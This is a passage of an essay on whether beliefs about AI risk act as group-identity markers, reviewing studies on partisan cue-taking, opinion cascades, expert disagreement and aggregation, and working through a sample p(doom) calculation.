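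Some beliefs change when the group's leaders change theirs. If a well-known researcher moves her date for AGI from 2030 to 2035 and thousands of readers do the same within a week, they may simply be following her. But she may have published a good argument, and it is reasonable to defer to someone who studies the question full time. It would be more suspicious if her readers changed their dates before she gave her reasons, or if they ignored an equally qualified researcher outside the group who made the same change for the same reasons.

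Finally, people may fail to revise one belief separately from the others when the evidence calls for it. A jump in benchmark scores is a reason to expect AGI sooner but has little bearing on whether legislators are competent. Someone whose timelines don't change, or who also becomes more pessimistic about legislators, may be protecting the beliefs as a set. But someone who already expected those scores has no reason to change either belief.

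One sign alone is weak evidence that a belief marks group membership. Several signs together are stronger evidence, because an innocent explanation for one may not explain the others. For example, shared evidence could explain why a group's members agree, but not why they would drop the belief on the same day their leaders did.

### Experiments on group influence

Cohen's *Party Over Policy* is the best-known evidence that people take their opinions from their group. Cohen gave 79 politically committed students a fabricated newspaper report about a welfare programme. In one version, the programme offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, full medical insurance, housing subsidies and college tuition. In the other, it offered $250 a month and partial medical insurance. Cohen also described the programme as having the support of either 95% of House Democrats and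 10% of House Republicans, or the reverse.

On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the programme 5.46 if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if they opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 if Republicans supported it and 2.69 if they opposed it. The programme's generosity had no direct effect on either group's ratings. Yet the students rated the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government as far stronger influences on their opinions than what the typical Democrat or Republican believes.

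Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, liberals who saw no party labels preferred the generous programme, by 4.75 to 3.31. Liberals who were told that Democrats supported the harsh programme, or that Republicans supported the generous one, preferred the harsh one, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who knew more about welfare were just as susceptible to the labels. In a third experiment, conservatives who saw party labels said they had read as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details.

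A student who shares her party's values has some reason to trust nearly all its members of Congress over her own reading of one article. Her belief that they hadn't influenced her is harder to defend. Someone who thinks she worked out the answer herself won't ask whether the people she is deferring to are reliable.

Later research suggests Cohen's result is an extreme case. Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea. Changing the parties' positions moved support by 12% to 22%, but changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties also moved it, by 5% to 12%. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that people rely less on party cues when they get clear information about a policy, while urging them to think harder makes no measurable difference. Party influence also appears outside the laboratory. *Partisan Influence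 on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, by Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, used two welfare reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms their own party had initiated.

Cohen's experiments concern one policy at a time. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, showed how group influence can connect opinions on unrelated subjects. They recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and randomly divided them between ten separate "worlds". Everyone gave opinions on up to 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far in that world. In the other two, they saw nothing about earlier answers.

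Seeing the earlier answers more than doubled the gap between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with their party, the average gap in agreement rose from 10 percentage points to 29. But on 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were the more supportive party in at least one world and Republicans in at least one other. The later party split correlated much more strongly with the positions of the first ten people to answer (r = 0.67) than with the split among people who answered independently (r = 0.18).

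The correlations between issues were just as arbitrary. Of the 190 pairs of issues, 129 became significantly correlated in at least one world with social influence. On average, the correlations in one world explained only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to doubt that life would be better in a hundred years (r = −0.23), while in another they tended to expect that it would be (r = 0.20). People in either world could probably have invented a reason why their side's opinions belonged together.

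Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had no firm opinions, and they used party colours and the words "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican" to strengthen the influence. When they repeated the experiment as a game in which participants first considered why a party might hold each position, the influence weakened. In that version, the independent answers predicted the party split better than the first ten people did (0.69 against 0.42). Thinking about the content of an issue seems to partly protect people from this influence.

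Beliefs about AI risk fall somewhere between these two versions. Many of the questions were unfamiliar when a few early writers took positions on them, so who happened to write first could have shaped which answers now go together. But AI researchers spend years thinking about the content, far longer than the minutes these participants spent. The effect should be largest among people who follow the debate without working on it, and on questions with little evidence, such as how the world would react to an AI accident.

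### A more generous explanation

People can also drift towards their group's views without conforming. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that this can happen even if they sensibly try to find the truth at every step. He went to a liberal university in a city, while an old friend tended bar in a rural town. Neither had strong opinions when they parted, but both could have predicted that their opinions about guns would diverge.

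His explanation depends on evidence that is easier to recognise on one side of a question than on the other. For example, a puzzle might ask whether any word fits a string with missing letters. Finding a word makes you certain, but if you don't find one, your confidence should fall only a little, because you may have missed one. Each attempt makes you more accurate on average, but over many puzzles your average confidence that a word exists will predictably rise, perhaps from 50% to 60%.

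The people someone works with can also affect which arguments she learns to fault. If she spends her days among people worried about AI, she becomes practised at finding flaws in reassuring arguments. When she finds one, she knows the argument fails, but when she finds no flaw in an alarming argument, she is less sure what to conclude. Her friend at a start-up becomes practised at finding flaws in alarming arguments. They can't both be right, but both are investigating honestly, and an observer can still predict their conclusions from where they work. So membership can predict a belief without anyone being tribal.

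### Seeing risk and benefit as opposites

People sometimes judge a technology's risks and benefits from a single feeling about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. They then see low benefit wherever they see high risk, even though a powerful technology will often have plenty of both.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey of 1,100 Germans on 71 statements about what AI might do or become within ten years. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements for risk, usefulness, likelihood and how positive they seemed. People who saw more risk on average tended to see less benefit (r = −0.64). Statements rated as riskier also tended to be rated as less beneficial (r = −0.52).

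Some of the negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit is reasonable, because topics differ in both. Criminal misuse of AI, for example, is risky and benefits almost no one but the criminals. The correlation across people is more suspicious, although participants who happened to be assigned worse topics would also have reported more risk and less benefit.

By contrast, people who expected more of the developments to happen saw slightly more risk (0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14), and they were neither more positive nor more negative about AI overall. So among ordinary Germans, liking or disliking AI seems to have influenced judgements of whether it is good much more than forecasts of what it will do. This counts against the idea that a general factor of doom determines every answer, at least among the public.

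Not everyone treats risk and benefit as opposites. *Beyond Risk Reduction* reports that a growing number of studies find people often rate AI as both high-risk and high-benefit, and argues that attitudes to AI are often ambivalent.

A different kind of general feeling may connect people's worries about AI with their worries about unrelated dangers. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults from a nationally representative Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most alarmed group made up 29% of the sample. The more a group worried about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding and drunk driving.

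The risk from AI is no reason to think that one's neighbours drive drunk. Heninger proposed a similar check, which was whether people who are pessimistic about AI are also pessimistic about other things. Rafe and colleagues attribute the result to worldviews that shape how people see many kinds of danger, but it could also come from a tendency to choose the strongest option in any survey question. Either way, the result is good evidence that something general affects the public's answers about AI, though people who study AI risk for a living may be less affected.

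### How the two camps respond to evidence

The most thorough attempt to get people worried about AI risk and sceptics to change each other's minds is the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, held in April and May 2023. The 11 worried participants were experts whom the institute found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

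The two groups' forecasts changed very little. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that even these changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding isn't a good explanation for the disagreement. Questions due to be settled by 2030 didn't account for most of it either. The best of these questions concerned whether AI systems would be able to operate autonomously by 2030, and the institute expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

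Other results fit poorly with the apparent explanation for this, that the groups were resisting evidence. When the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. People defending a tribal position would probably not have agreed so closely when asked about a different date and outcome. Both groups could also describe their starting points, which differed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group reasoned that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Eight weeks of debate supplied little direct evidence about which starting point is better.

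For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Participants may have expected to follow their friends. The institute thought it more likely that they would treat the change as evidence, because if people whose reasoning you trust have become much more worried, something surprising has probably happened.

A sceptic might put the risk at 1% and think there is a 10% chance that her peers will be much more worried by 2030. If she would raise her estimate to 5% in that case, she should lower it to about 0.6% otherwise, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 1%. Her answers are consistent, but a conformist could give the same ones. To tell the difference, someone could ask what she would believe if she learned everything her peers had learned but not what they concluded. If she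 would still say about 5%, she is using her peers as a source of information. If she would stay near 1% until she heard their conclusions, she is more likely to be following them.

Recruitment also limits what the study can show. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, and drew them mostly from two communities, so community was bound to predict belief.

Field tried a lighter intervention in his survey of AI experts. He randomly gave each expert one of four short texts: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not significantly, and the four texts had similar effects. Field took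 this as support for his view that experts hold distinct and robust worldviews, and suggested that people may be defensive.

The experiment is weak evidence for that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. If their ratings before and after correlated at 0.8, the experiment would have missed a real half-point difference between two texts about four times in ten. Experts may also have seen the arguments before, in which case five minutes of reading gave them nothing new. Some of them had specific objections. One complained that the text naively extended a trend on a graph, which is a criticism of the argument even if he was also being defensive.

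Field found that the most worried experts knew more about AI safety research and slightly less about practical machine learning. The disagreement may therefore be honest, with each side responding reasonably to the literature it knows.

Newcomers seem much easier to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose less,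 from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer.

How much people moved depended on how familiar they already were with the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

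Before the event, an hour with one speaker, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with their estimates of the risk. Afterwards, less familiar people gave higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25). This is what we would expect if people respond to arguments that are new to them, or if newcomers are easier to sway.

The study had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. They could match the before and after answers of only 89 of about 180 attendees. Another 40 answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the change. The questions covered only the subject of the talk. A question on another subject, such as whether governments can enforce treaties, could have shown whether people were accepting one argument or adopting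 a whole outlook.

Fear can also raise an estimate without any new argument. One campaigner for a pause in AI development wrote that her probability of the worst outcomes had risen from 20–40% in 2023 to about 60%. She attributed this partly to advances in AI and to politics, but mainly to feeling scared and powerless every day. Few people are so candid, and optimists who build AI products every day presumably have feelings that lower their estimates.

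### Beliefs that might be identity markers

Some critics think that AI is both useless and dangerous, and some supporters think that it will transform the world and is safe. Both pairs fit the affect heuristic, since each reflects one overall judgment of AI as good or bad. The direct evidence mostly links usefulness with danger, because an AI that can design medicines can probably help design poisons, and one that can do neither is less of a threat.

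Both pairs of beliefs can also be reasonable. One of Field's respondents doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI but thought people could certainly use AI where it was inappropriate, for instance by letting a neural network directly control a vehicle. A weak system can be dangerous if people trust it too much. Someone else could expect very capable AI to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and disease faster than it helps attackers. You can test whether a person holds the reasonable version by showing them that AI is more capable than they thought. The critic should become less worried about unreliable systems and more worried about misuse. The supporter should expect larger benefits and re-examine his reasons for thinking AI is safe. If the critic only looks for another failure, or the supporter only celebrates, they probably hold the belief for some reason other than the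 evidence.

The view that warning incidents will change nothing is one view Korzekwa couldn't derive from the rest of the pessimistic model. It is a forecast about institutions, so it should change with what institutions do. It apparently did for some people in the adversarial collaboration. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. At least those three hadn't made hopelessness part of their identity. Someone who dismisses every official response as too small, without ever having said what would be large enough, looks more like a person protecting a belief. So does an optimist who is sure that society will fix each problem as it appears and counts every incident as proof that the system works.

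Open-weight models are a good test because the direct evidence gives people worried about AI reasons both to support and to oppose them. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model, and nobody can recall it afterwards. That helps terrorists and criminals, but it also makes it harder for a few companies or governments to monopolise AI. Someone who fears both misuse and power concentration should therefore be torn, and people who fear both equally should reach different conclusions. If nearly everyone in one community opposes open weights and nearly everyone in another supports them, even when they rate the two dangers alike, group membership is probably determining their views. Similarly, supporters who firmly believe both that open weights are worth the risk and that the risk is small should have separate evidence for each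 belief, because the first does not imply the second.

Views on companies' motives have even less to do with the technical questions. Some critics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful and to distract people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions each step of that argument. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment in AI and the fear of it, and companies also express strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. A more careful form of the worry doesn't depend on motives. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

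A company's motive for issuing a warning is at most weak evidence about whether the warning is true, since a company can profit from saying something accurate. Selective distrust is therefore a useful sign. A critic may dismiss a company's warnings as marketing and its reassurances as lies. A supporter may treat the warnings as an attempt to get rules that hurt smaller rivals, and the reassurances as expert testimony. Worried people sometimes do the reverse, quoting executives who admit the danger and ignoring the same executives when they say they can manage it. It is reasonable to believe an admission that goes against the speaker's interests, but that rule has to apply no matter which side finds the admission inconvenient.

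High estimates of p(doom) may sometimes serve a political purpose. The campaigner who described her fear also suspects that many people in AI safety are libertarians who need to believe catastrophe is nearly certain to justify regulation, and that this pushes their estimates above 90%. Another person familiar with the community replied that he often heard people say a 1%, 5% or 10% risk was enough, and that he found nobody arguing otherwise in a brief search. A survey could test her theory. If she is right, then among people who want strict regulation and agree on the technical questions, libertarians should have a higher p(doom) than everyone else.

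### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

Surveys so far differ on which political side worries more about AI. If beliefs about AI were becoming marks of party loyalty, the same side should be more worried each time. Rafe and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that conservatives and people with less formal education tend to express more concern about AI. *LLMs for health* (2026), which asked about chatbots that give health advice, found that people on the left and people with more education saw greater risks. The two results don't contradict each other, because the second concerns only one use of AI, but they don't show a settled link between politics and fear of AI.

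Support for regulation is also broad. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that citizens in a range of political and economic settings have similar preferences. They mostly favour safety over innovation, public authority over self-regulation by companies, and international rules over national ones. Elites were less inclined than other people to put safety first and more inclined to want government in charge. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If the sample had been half Republicans and half Democrats, at least 40% of the less supportive party must have agreed. Opinion could not then have split entirely along party lines, though the gap between the parties could still have been large.

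Experiments by Macy and colleagues suggest that it would be hard to predict which party would take which side, because a few early, prominent positions could decide it. Each party could argue for either side. Republicans could stress competition with China or AI's threat to traditional ways of life, and Democrats could stress corporate power or the benefits to medicine. If party leaders do take opposite sides, researchers will have an unusually clear test of whether beliefs about AI mark group membership. Voters might reasonably follow leaders who share their values on whether to regulate AI, but their views on takeoff speed or the difficulty of alignment should not change unless the leaders have given them new evidence.

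## How much confidence to give up

Joshi and Hedden disagree about whether belonging to a cluster should worry a person, but they give similar advice about any one disputed question. Unless she has good evidence of her own, she should be less sure of her answer than people in her camp usually are.

### What Joshi and Hedden advise

Joshi suggests becoming less confident in a view or adopting a milder version of it, such as supporting a minimum wage of $12 an hour instead of $15. For forecasts, these are often the same change. Nora could lower her probability that alignment is very hard from 90% to 75%, or keep 2030 as her most likely date for AGI but give more weight to the 2040s.

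In his view, how much confidence Nora should give up depends on how tightly opinions cluster, how far apart the clusters are and how many logically independent questions they cover. Someone who holds all of a camp's views tentatively has less to give up. Nora also has less to explain than a partisan with nine unrelated opinions, because the speed of AI progress links several of her answers.

Nora could leave her cluster by switching a few views at random, but Joshi thinks this is hardly better than Bill's tea leaves. It would usually make her less accurate. If she has a 60% chance of being right on each of nine questions, she should expect to get 5.4 right, but only 4.6 after reversing four answers at random.

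He would rather she looked for the evidence that people on the other side have. If her reading has been one-sided, some of her views may then change for good reasons. Looking for that evidence will probably help newcomers most, since participants' estimates barely moved in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

Hedden gives a more exact rule, based on his model in which one cluster has formed around the truth. If a person can't tell which cluster that is, her confidence in an answer should roughly equal the share of clusters with that answer. With two clusters, her confidence falls to about 0.5 on questions where they differ and rises to nearly 1 where they agree. Unlike Joshi's argument, the rule also applies to someone with mixed views who is outside the clusters.

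The advice about questions on which both clusters agree is too optimistic if the members of each cluster are just following a leader. Suppose the two leaders judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. When they agree, they have a 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, chance of being right. Both clusters can also make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both underestimated AI progress.

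Giving the camps equal weight also affects them very unequally. After the adversarial collaboration, their median estimates of existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%, which average about 10%. A worried person who adopts that figure halves her estimate, while a sceptic multiplies his by more than eighty. The geometric mean of the odds would give them both about 1.7% instead. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one camp has the right figure and has no idea which, as in Hedden's model, but few people know so little.

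### What can break the tie

Hedden doesn't expect everyone to stay at 50% confidence, because people usually have some direct evidence. He follows the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who argued in 2005 that such evidence still counts after you learn who believes what. If experiments showed that a training method reliably gave AI systems the intended goals, a person could be well above 50% confident that alignment is manageable, even if the clusters still disagreed.

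A stronger view would be that only the direct evidence matters, so Nora can ignore the clusters if she has judged that evidence correctly. Joshi's pet therapy example counts against this view, but he accepts that later evidence can cancel such a warning, such as a finding that the experiment had very few participants.

We can combine direct evidence with facts about how it reached us. Suppose Nora starts at 50% on whether alignment is very hard. She then reads some alarming results, which she would have had a 90% chance of seeing if alignment is very hard and a 10% chance if it isn't. Her confidence should rise to 90%. But suppose there is an even chance that her friends pass on only alarming results, and that with such filtering she would have had a 90% chance of seeing them whether or not alignment is very hard. Her chance of seeing them if it isn't very hard is now 50%, so her confidence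 should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If she searches more widely, finds the results just as alarming, and now thinks there is only a 10% chance of such filtering, her confidence should be 83%. Looking for the other side's evidence can therefore restore confidence as well as reduce it.

How a person formed her belief can also break the tie. Suppose that, in Hedden's model, she belongs to one of two clusters. If she realises that she followed a leader, she should become nearly certain of the other cluster's answer, because her own cluster can't be the one that formed around the truth. This is bad advice if the other cluster also follows a leader. If she realises that she thought for herself, she has strong but not decisive evidence that her cluster is right.

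People are poor judges of whether they think for themselves, as Cohen's experiments showed. Suppose 90% of independent thinkers and 60% of followers believe that they think for themselves. Someone who starts with a 50% chance of being an independent thinker, and then concludes that she is one, should raise that chance only to 60%. If she concludes instead that she is a follower, the chance that she is right is 80%.

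Specific memories may be more reliable. Nora could ask herself whether she already expected governments to fail before she joined her community. She could also ask how the community came to hold that view. If its members started with ordinary opinions and changed them after doing research, their agreement is better evidence than if the community attracted people who already agreed.

Track records help less than one might hope, since neither experts nor superforecasters came out ahead overall in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

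### Deferring to a trusted group

Most people can't assess alignment research themselves, so they have to rely on others. The philosopher Elise Woodard sets out a similar argument about politics in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*. Citizens often can't work out political questions alone, and suspending judgement on all of them is a bad option, so they should defer to others. Regina Rini, Neil Levy and other philosophers add that people can reasonably defer to members of their own party, because a voter who defers to people who share her values is only using better-informed people to work out what those values support.

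Woodard accepts that this would often be reasonable if parties worked that way, but she argues that they mostly don't. American voters often get their values from their party. In one study she cites, when voters' positions no longer matched their party, 53% of the changes were to the position and 28% to the party. She also thinks deference is rational only if people defer because the source is reliable. A son who believes everything his parents tell him because he wants their love isn't being rational, even if his parents are always right.

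Deference can also mislead the people who need it most. Lau and Redlawsk found that relying heavily on party labels and similar shortcuts made less politically sophisticated voters worse at choosing the candidate they would have picked with full information.

Woodard's evidence mainly concerns American parties, so it may not carry over to communities that discuss AI. But the argument from shared values is also weaker for forecasts, since caring about the same things as Nora doesn't make someone a better judge of when AGI will arrive. People also trust like-minded advisers too much. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues that Woodard describes, participants classifying shapes preferred advice from people who shared their politics over advice from more accurate people, even though they could see the advisers' track records.

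Nora would make a similar mistake if she trusted an alignment researcher about Congress. She could instead choose whom to trust on each question, such as alignment researchers on training methods and political scientists on legislatures. Her views might then stop matching one camp's without her switching any at random. Woodard also suggests that people study a few questions carefully and hold weaker beliefs, or none, about the rest. Someone who wants a p(doom) still needs an estimate for every step, but she can use a wide range for the steps she hasn't studied.

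### How many opinions twenty experts amount to

Averaging many experts may seem a good way to avoid depending on one camp. It works because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but errors that the experts share don't. If n experts make equally large errors, and the errors of every pair correlate at ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Twenty experts at ρ = 0.5 therefore count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. If each is typically wrong by ten years about when AGI will arrive, their average will typically be wrong by about 7.2 years. With twenty independent experts, it would be wrong by about 2.2.

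Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that such limits tend to be surprisingly low.

Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to research cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Twenty such forecasters would count as about three to seven independent ones. Spiro also tested the language models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, so their three answers count as about 1.2 independent opinions.

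Adding different kinds of judges makes a group more independent than adding similar ones does, but a more independent group isn't always more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better. Six leading models counted as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8. But the most accurate majority vote used only three leading models and was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group.

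When experts fall into independent camps, the best method is to average within each camp and then take a weighted average of the camps, according to *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021). Suppose 18 worried experts put the risk at 20% and two sceptics put it at 1%. The plain average is 18.1%, but weighting the camps equally gives 10.5%. One camp may deserve more weight because it is more reliable, but not because a survey reached more of its members.

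The correlation in this formula measures whether experts miss the truth in the same direction on the same question, whereas the survey correlations discussed earlier compare people's answers to different questions. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) shows that experts' errors can correlate even if their forecasts vary independently, because the same surprise can make them all wrong in the same direction. Suppose forecasts of AGI vary by about five years around a shared expectation, and the true date typically differs from that expectation by ten years. The errors then correlate at 10² / (5² + 10²), or 0.8, and twenty experts count as about 1.2 independent ones. This probably also explains some of the correlation that Spiro found.

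Experts can also agree because they are all correct, in which case they share no errors, so agreement alone doesn't reveal ρ, the correlation between their errors. To measure it, researchers need questions with known answers, and nobody yet knows the answers to questions about extinction by 2100.

Experts' estimates are even harder to average when the experts have heard one another's. Social influence makes estimates converge without making them more accurate, according to research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). Suppose one expert puts the risk at 40% and two others privately put it at 10%, for an average of 20%. If those two move halfway towards the first, to 25%, before answering, the average becomes 30%, and the first expert's opinion has two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third. A survey can reduce this problem by asking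 people what they thought before taking anyone else's view into account.

### A worked example

Ingrid thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100. Similar estimates are common on the forum where she learned about AI risk, and she wants to know how much of her confidence comes from the forum.

She begins by listing the questions her figure depends on: whether AGI will arrive by 2100, whether takeoff will be fast, whether alignment will fail, and, if it does, whether people will fail to contain the result. Misuse is a separate route to catastrophe, so she leaves it until later.

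She then uses the earlier table to mark the real links. A fast takeoff makes both failures more likely, but she treats them as otherwise independent and answers those two questions separately. She writes down each answer before calculating the total, so she can't adjust them to reach 70%.

Ingrid gives AGI by 2100 a probability of 90%. These are her other estimates, assuming that AGI arrives:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
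|---|---|---|
| Chance of this takeoff | 40% | 60% |
| Alignment fails | 60% | 25% |
| People fail to contain the result | 80% | 40% |
| All three | 19.2% | 6% |

The two totals add up to 25.2%, and multiplying by 90% gives about 23%. If she includes a separate 5% chance of catastrophe from misuse, her p(doom) is about 27%.

This is far below 70%. To get back to 70%, she would have to think alignment failure and failed containment were each about 87% likely once AGI existed. If she remembers good evidence for such figures, she should correct her estimates. If she doesn't, the 70% probably came from her general outlook or from the forum, and she should move most of the way to 27%. She shouldn't treat 27% as exact, though. The misalignment part is 23%, but it would be 36% if every estimate in the table were ten points too low, or 12% if they were all ten points too high.

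The procedure can understate the risk if Ingrid treats linked steps as independent. Had she ignored takeoff speed and multiplied the average chances of the two failures, she would have got 20% instead of 23%. The error can be much larger with more steps and stronger links. If six steps are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all six happening is about 1.6%. But suppose the steps are otherwise independent but all depend on one premise that is 50% likely, and each has a 90% chance if the premise is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all six is about 27%.

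A long list of steps can also make the estimate too low, even if the steps are independent. Seven steps at 80% each give a total of 21%, so someone who splits the story into many steps and is reluctant to assign any of them 99% will get a low total. Treating separate routes to catastrophe as independent can make the estimate too high. Two routes with a 20% chance each give a 36% chance of catastrophe if they are independent, but only 20% if they always happen together.

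Ingrid could also take every estimate from the forum, and then the arithmetic would only reproduce the forum's outlook. She could make a second estimate from a different premise, such as the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and average the two, which should help somewhat. Research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* finds that this works better than asking the same person twice, although averaging one person's estimates helps less than averaging different people's.

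A sceptic can do the same exercise. If he puts the risk from misaligned AI at 0.1% but agrees with Ingrid that AGI will probably arrive by 2100, he must think either that failed alignment and failed containment are each only about 3% likely, or that one of them is almost impossible.
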